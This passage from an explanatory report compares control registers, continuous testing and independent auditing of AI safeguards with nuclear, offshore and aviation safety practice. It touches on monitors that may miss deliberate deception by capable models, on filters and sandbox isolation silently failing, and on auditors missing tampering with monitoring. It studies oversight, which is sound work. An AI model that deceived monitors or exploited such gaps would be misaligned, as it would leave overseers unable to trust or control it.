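Developers can reasonably argue that a fixed list would soon be out of date. OpenAI expects its training guidelines to keep changing as it learns, and its controls changed several times between July and November 2026. A company bound to its June list might have been slower to add better isolation.

This is a good argument against writing particular controls into law, but a weaker one against keeping a register. A nuclear fuel plant can change many of its listed controls without prior approval if it follows set rules and updates its records. An AI developer could do the same, recording a date, a reason and a new test for each change. The register would be especially useful when controls change quickly, because people would otherwise rely on test results for a safeguard that no longer exists.

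Numbers are harder to defend, because nobody has a good way to measure how often a monitor will miss deliberate deception by a model more capable than any before it. A common measure of capability is also hard to find. In December 2026, the Greek site InfoCom reported an OpenAI proposal that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning in steps.

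A poorly supported estimate can still be better than an unstated one if the register shows how weak the support is. If a developer gave its monitor of deceptive models a PFD of 1, as the hospital does for controls it cannot measure, the calculation would show how reliable the remaining controls would have to be. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that quantifying risks helps it set research priorities. Managers might treat a provisional figure as a measurement, so the register would need to record the uncertainty prominently.

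A public register that gave each filter's miss rate, its exceptions and the languages it handles worst would help attackers choose a method. A regulator can avoid this by reading the full register in private, as the NRC does when it examines a fuel plant's analysis on site. California's law also allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. They must describe what they removed and give their reasons as far as they safely can, and they must keep the original for five years.

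The public could still see how many controls an argument relies on, what each one is for and who is responsible, without learning how to defeat them. Competition makes companies reluctant to publish even that much unless their competitors do too. In its proposal, OpenAI calls for common standards, partly so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Such a body could agree on a register's fields well before its members agree on the numbers to put in them.

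## How are relied-on controls checked once the system is running?

A standards body could decide what goes into a register, but a correct entry can become wrong when a contractor leaves a padlock off, an engineer reroutes a pipe, or a company updates a model. Hazardous industries therefore keep checking their controls for as long as the system runs.

### Looking after the listed items

An American nuclear fuel plant must apply management measures, such as maintenance and testing, to every item it relies on for safety. Section 70.62(d), which FindLaw reproduces, lets the plant grade these measures by how much each item reduces risk. Suppose a valve makes one accident a thousand times less likely, and a sampling procedure makes another ten times less likely. The plant could test the valve every month and observe the sampling once a year. This saves effort, but if the analysts have underrated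 a control, it will get too little maintenance and its faults may stay hidden longer.

The plant must also keep a record of failures for inspectors to see. When staff find that an item has failed, they note the function it should have performed, the cause, the other items affected and what they did about it. They also record or estimate how long the item was out of action. An analyst can use that duration to check the reliability calculation. If a valve's listed probability of failure on demand (PFD) is based on hidden faults lasting three months on average, and the records show them lasting a year, the true PFD may be about four times the listed figure.

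Many failures begin with a change that seemed harmless. eCFR's *§ 70.72 Facility changes and change process* requires fuel plants to assess any change to equipment, computer programs or people's tasks before making it. The plant must work out the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new procedures or training, who must authorise it, and whether the safety analysis needs revising. A temporary change must have an approved duration.

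The plant can then go ahead without asking the NRC, unless the change would do one of the following:

- create a new type of accident sequence that could exceed the limits on harm
- use a process, technology or control system that the plant has no experience with
- remove a necessary item without an equivalent replacement
- alter an item that is the only protection in a serious accident sequence

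The plant keeps its written reasons until the licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary of its changes every year.

Inspectors use those summaries to choose which changes to examine. According to NRC's *Plant Modifications* (2026), they should include some changes that the plant called minor, since these usually get less review. They should also check that nobody is using temporary changes to avoid fixing a long-standing fault. For a sole item, even a change that improves its safety function counts as an alteration and needs approval.

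Inspectors also consider what several changes do together. In one NRC example, a plant switches an enclosure's air supply from dry air to moist air. The air system still works, so an engineer who checked only that system would not notice that moisture can now reach the uranium and make a chain reaction more likely.

### Reporting a failure, and the 2026 proposals

Plants must report some failures before the annual summary. Under NRC's *Appendix A to Part 70*, a plant has one hour to report that no listed item is still available and reliable in one of its accident sequences. It has 24 hours if losing an item leaves it short of the required safety level but some protection remains. It also has 24 hours if it is in a state that it analyzed incorrectly or not at all, and fails to meet the requirements as a result.

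The licensing proposal that would take some buildings off the list would also relax these reporting requirements. A plant could use its own likelihood threshold to decide which failed or degraded items to report within 24 hours. Suppose a plant must keep an accident rarer than once in 100,000 years, and a fault raises its likelihood to once in 50,000 years. If the NRC had accepted a reporting threshold of once in 10,000 years, the plant would no longer have to report that fault.

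The NRC argues that a plant may have good reasons for a different threshold, such as the number of serious accident sequences on its site, and that the equipment would not change. This is reasonable for one plant, but the regulator would see fewer near misses and could take longer to notice the same weak valve at several plants.

Other changes would extend the deadline for some follow-up reports from 30 to 60 days, and plants would no longer have to tell the NRC when they plan a news release about a safety matter or notify another agency. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) reports that comments closed on 10 August and that the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 2 February 2027. That is about ten weeks after the deadline in the presidential order.

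### An independent examiner offshore

Fuel plants mostly check themselves, and the NRC samples their work. Britain's offshore operators must also bring in an independent competent person, usually from a specialist inspection company. HSE's *Verification* describes the aim as assurance that critical equipment is suitable and stays suitable for the life of the installation. The scheme works roughly as follows:

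1. The operator writes a performance standard for each safety-critical element, for example how much water a fire pump must deliver and how soon.
2. The operator and the examiner draw up a written scheme that sets out what the examiner will look at.
3. The examiner decides whether each element is suitable in the first place, using design documents, certificates, test results and records of modifications.
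4. While the installation runs, the examiner checks that the elements remain in good condition and still meet their standards.
5. The operator records the findings, acts on them and keeps the scheme under review.

HSE's *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable' at the commencement* states that the examiner needs to look at more than maintenance, because good maintenance can't correct a bad design. Some operators had assumed that checking maintenance was enough. The performance standard may also need to change when engineers learn more about a hazard. The examiner must sample enough documents to be confident that the operator's process produces sound equipment, but doesn't have to read them all.

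The examiner has no legal duties under these regulations. The operator is responsible for the scheme, so it can't blame the examiner if the scheme is poor. An examiner who finds damage may not also repair it. Another employee of the same company may do the repair if the company has strong safeguards for independence.

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, written for inspectors under the earlier version of the rules, lists examples of faults that should lead to enforcement. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for an AI company.

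| Fault offshore | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| No adequate written scheme | Staff test the filters when they have time |
| Some critical elements are missing from the list | The register omits the service that connects a test environment to the internet |
| Elements are unsuitable or in poor condition | A filter trained only on English guards a product that people use in 40 languages |
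| The scheme is unsuitable, or nobody carries it out | The monthly attack tests stopped when the team reorganised |
| The examiner lacks competence or independence | The team that built the monitor also certifies it |
| Nobody reviews the scheme | The tests date from before the model could use tools |
| No verification records exist | The company reports that a filter passed but can't produce the results |

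Inspectors have found that an examiner can check each listed item competently and still not understand the items as a whole. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes a trial of a new kind of inspection. A team of specialists read an offshore installation's safety case and verification documents, and picked two or three potential serious accidents whose risks the operator seemed to be managing badly. Inspectors then asked the operator and the examiner open questions about the equipment meant to prevent those accidents.

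Examiners did not always have an up-to-date "line of sight" from the hazards in the safety case to the equipment that protected against them. Without it, they couldn't tell whether the list of equipment was complete. The loss of the drilling rig Interocean 2 shows the danger. Its stability assessment had used a generic case in which a ship collides with the rig, but the rig sank during a tow after loose cargo tore off deck vents and seawater entered a very large central space.

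Potter and Holroyd worked for the regulator, and they don't report how many installations had the problem. Their finding is still plausible, because an examiner who works from a list has little reason to look for anything the list omits.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The crew had no way to put the fire out, and all 14 people aboard died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably escaped into a bay near the wing and reached a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines.

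The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, condemned all three organisations in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found the safety case full of errors and thought that preparing it had been the best opportunity to discover the danger. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm that belief.

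BAE Systems presented the work as finished when more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% were unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had not told its customer how much work remained. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports.

The danger had built up through changes made over 20 years. The hot-air pipe was part of the original design. Around 1979 engineers added a cooling system that kept the pipe hot for long periods in flight, and in 1989 the aircraft received permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which created a new way for fuel to escape. A check on cumulative changes, like the one NRC inspectors now make, would have had a good chance of connecting these facts.

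Failure records could also have helped. The safety case rated a fuel leak in that bay as improbable, but the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year. Not all of them were in that bay, but the number should have made someone question the rating. In November 2004, almost two years before the accident, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. A rule requiring the analysis to be reopened after such an event might have exposed the problem then.

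An examiner who checked only the aircraft's condition could have missed the hazard, because the pipe was where the designers had put it. Reading the reports would at least have shown how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ was a separate company with the right expertise, but it did not provide an independent check. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that concentrate on the main risks. He also recommended an independent regulator for military aircraft, which the ministry set up in 2010.

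### Testing AI controls while people use them

A deployed filter, like an idle valve, needs routine tests because it can fail without anyone noticing. Somebody may switch it off by accident, and the system will keep answering requests as usual. If this happens once a year and staff restore the filter as soon as a test reveals the fault, the formula for hidden faults gives the resulting increase in the filter's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

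| Time between tests | Average time the filter is off | Added to the filter's PFD |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 days | 0.042 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 0.0096 |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.0014 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 0.00006 |

A filter with a target of 0.001 therefore needs tests more often than once a day. This should be easy, because a program can send one stored harmful request every hour and alert someone if the system answers. The program must send the request by every route that real requests take. For example, a test through the public product would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors.

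A company can test isolation in a similar way. A program inside the test environment keeps trying to reach an outside address, and the company stops the run if the program succeeds. This would catch an open internet connection of the kind Anthropic found in 2026. It would not catch a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, so the company would also need people to attack the environment.

One test request an hour will show that a filter is off, but not that it has become slightly worse. To detect a small decline, the imaginary hospital could plant 20 lethal drafts a month among the real ones that its learned checker reads. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners inspect. The hospital would need a reliable way to withdraw the planted drafts before they reach a patient.

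The register gives the checker a PFD of 0.05, so it should miss about one planted draft a month. The hospital could investigate if the checker misses four or more in a month. If the PFD is still 0.05, the checker will miss that many by chance in 1.6% of months, or about once in five years. If the PFD has risen to 0.2, it will do so in 59% of months, and the hospital has an 83% chance of noticing within two months. A smaller decline would take longer to detect. The hospital should also replace the planted drafts regularly, because pharmacists may learn to recognise them and developers may train the checker on them.

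The number of missed drafts is a safety performance indicator. The term comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products that first appeared in 2020. Such an indicator ties a measurement to one claim in the safety case and sets a threshold at which the claim is in doubt. The number of drafts the assistant writes each day would not qualify unless the safety case assumes a maximum.

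| Claim in the hospital's safety case | Indicator | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One draft in 1,000 is dangerous | Dangerous drafts found by any control or by a doctor | More than 30 in a month in which the assistant writes 17,000 |
| The checker misses 5% of lethal drafts | Planted drafts missed | 4 of 20 in a month |
| Pharmacists have time to review properly | Drafts reviewed per pharmacist per hour | More than 25 |
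| Staff can stop the assistant quickly | Time taken in unannounced drills | Any drill over the limit in the register |

The main advantage of these indicators is speed. The hospital expects deaths to be so rare that it could take thousands of years to learn from its accident record that the safety case was wrong, but it could discover within a month that dangerous drafts are twice as common as it assumed. On the Nimrod, the number of fuel leaks could have served as an indicator to check the claim that leaks were improbable.

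### How long may the system run without a control?

When something on an aircraft breaks, the airline's minimum equipment list specifies whether the aircraft may fly without it, and for how long. Many items must be repaired within three or ten days, and some must work before the aircraft can leave.

The hospital can calculate its own limits. Suppose it starts cautiously, with the short drug list and a tenth of its orders, so that the assistant writes two lethal drafts a year. With all three controls working, the hospital can expect 2 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00005 deaths a year, half its limit of 0.0001. That leaves the other half for periods when a control is out of service.

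| Control out of service | Expected deaths per year while it is out | Time out of service that uses up the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned checker | 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | About four months |
| Coded dose limit | 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 | About nine hours |

The first row uses a PFD of 0.1 for the pharmacist, who would see every draft that passes the coded limit, not just the hard ones that the checker misses.

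The sample entries stop the assistant when either control fails. The calculation supports that rule for the coded limit, because nine hours a year is very little and each order is a thousand times more dangerous than usual while the limit is off. For the checker, the hospital could reasonably allow a day or two for repairs, provided no other control is out then. It should write the rule down in advance, because staff deciding during a busy shift will be tempted to keep the system running.

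### Approving a new model, prompt or tool

An AI company could also use the four conditions for fuel plants to decide which changes need new approval. That approval might come from a regulator or from an internal safety board that the product team does not control.

| Change at the hospital | Why it would need approval |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a tool that sets infusion pumps | It creates a new type of accident sequence |
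| A trained model replaces the coded dose limit | The hospital has no experience of relying on one for this task |
| Repeat prescriptions skip the pharmacist | It removes a necessary control without an equivalent |
| Someone edits the prompt of the only monitor that looks for planted instructions | It alters the sole protection in a sequence |

Equivalence is the hardest condition to judge. A plant can often replace a valve with another of the same model and expect the same performance. But retraining a filter invalidates most of the earlier evidence, so the hospital would have to repeat its tests before calling the new version equivalent.

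A company that updates its models every week might find this slow. It could automate much of the testing, release each update to a few users first and keep the old version ready. It could also let staff make small changes on their own if the affected controls pass a fixed set of tests. But ten edits to a prompt might each pass and together remove an instruction that another control relies on, so someone should periodically test the whole system against its original safety case.

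### A proposal for auditing AI companies

These checks depend on the company being willing to carry them out and act on the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole company, because even a careful test of one model can miss a less protected version that staff use internally.

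The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; can query several versions of a model, with some filters off; some internal information | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities or basic safeguard failures | A gap between the company's documents and its practice |
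| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, full safety cases and staff interviews | Whether the company did its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, records and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Whether the company has carried out major training runs in secret, and whether changes have undermined earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
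| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the computing hardware | Whether the company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Suppose a company's register lists a filter as missing 1% of attacks and running on all traffic. At AAL-1, an auditor could roughly check the miss rate by attacking the filter, but would have to trust the company about where it runs. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests, read the logs and confirm that the audited model is the one the public uses. The auditor might still overlook a group of users outside the sample, like Anthropic's contractors. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would be much more likely to find them.

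Even at AAL-4, an auditor could not confirm a filter's PFD from too few or unrealistic tests, because the usual statistical limits on testing would still apply.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed further research. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the budgets of the largest developers.

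The proposal also addresses outdated reports. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed. A register could supply this list. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine each new release and major incident, and use software to watch for changes in settings. The field has not yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every prompt edit triggered one, the certificate would rarely be valid, but if the threshold were too high, a series of small edits would go unreviewed.

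Some of the authors work for organisations that could win business as auditors, such as the testing company UL Solutions, which is a reason to examine their case for compulsory or widespread audits carefully. They also propose limits on auditors that would make the work harder to win and less profitable.

### Laws and pledges on AI audits

So far, most AI companies' commitments to outside audits are voluntary. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to have annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models. The code makes exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

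Illinois's bill SB 315 concerns the duty to have an audit. California's bill AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have a state agency keep a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct. Auditors would have to enrol before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires. The register would help only if other laws required audits, and enrolment alone would not show that an auditor is competent.

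On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government, whereas an offshore operator can face enforcement action if it lacks a working verification scheme.

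In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Unlike an annual audit, an evaluator inside the company could notice that a monitor is off while a test is still running. The value of the pledge will depend on its terms. An evaluator who can read any log and publish without the company's permission might approach AAL-3, while one who sees only what the company chooses to show would provide little more than AAL-1.

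### Who pays the auditor?

Auditors have a reason to avoid upsetting a company that chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, measured how much this can distort what auditors report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did.

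For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the payment method. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the quality of an AI company's decisions. The experiment is still strong evidence that different arrangements can make auditors more honest.

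In Britain's offshore system, operators choose and pay their own examiners, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Potter and Holroyd count only four main examiners, partly because of mergers. The regulator compensates by inspecting how well each scheme works. AI auditing has no such regulator in most places, so a company that copied only the use of private examiners would lack one of the offshore system's main protections.

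Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and limit their other work for the companies they audit. They also want staff to wait before moving between auditors and audited companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They propose a non-profit body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, similar to the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

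These rules are hard to apply in a field with so few companies and experts. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. Many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the developers and still own shares in them.

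One compromise would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees work on narrow technical questions if they disclose their interests. Audit firms could also combine specialists from several organisations, since few have experts in all three of biology, computer security and machine learning. Much of the work on a register needs more common skills. Someone who has audited hospitals or chemical plants could check whether every control has an owner, whether the tests took place on time and whether anyone acted on the failures, while AI specialists judge whether the tests were any good.
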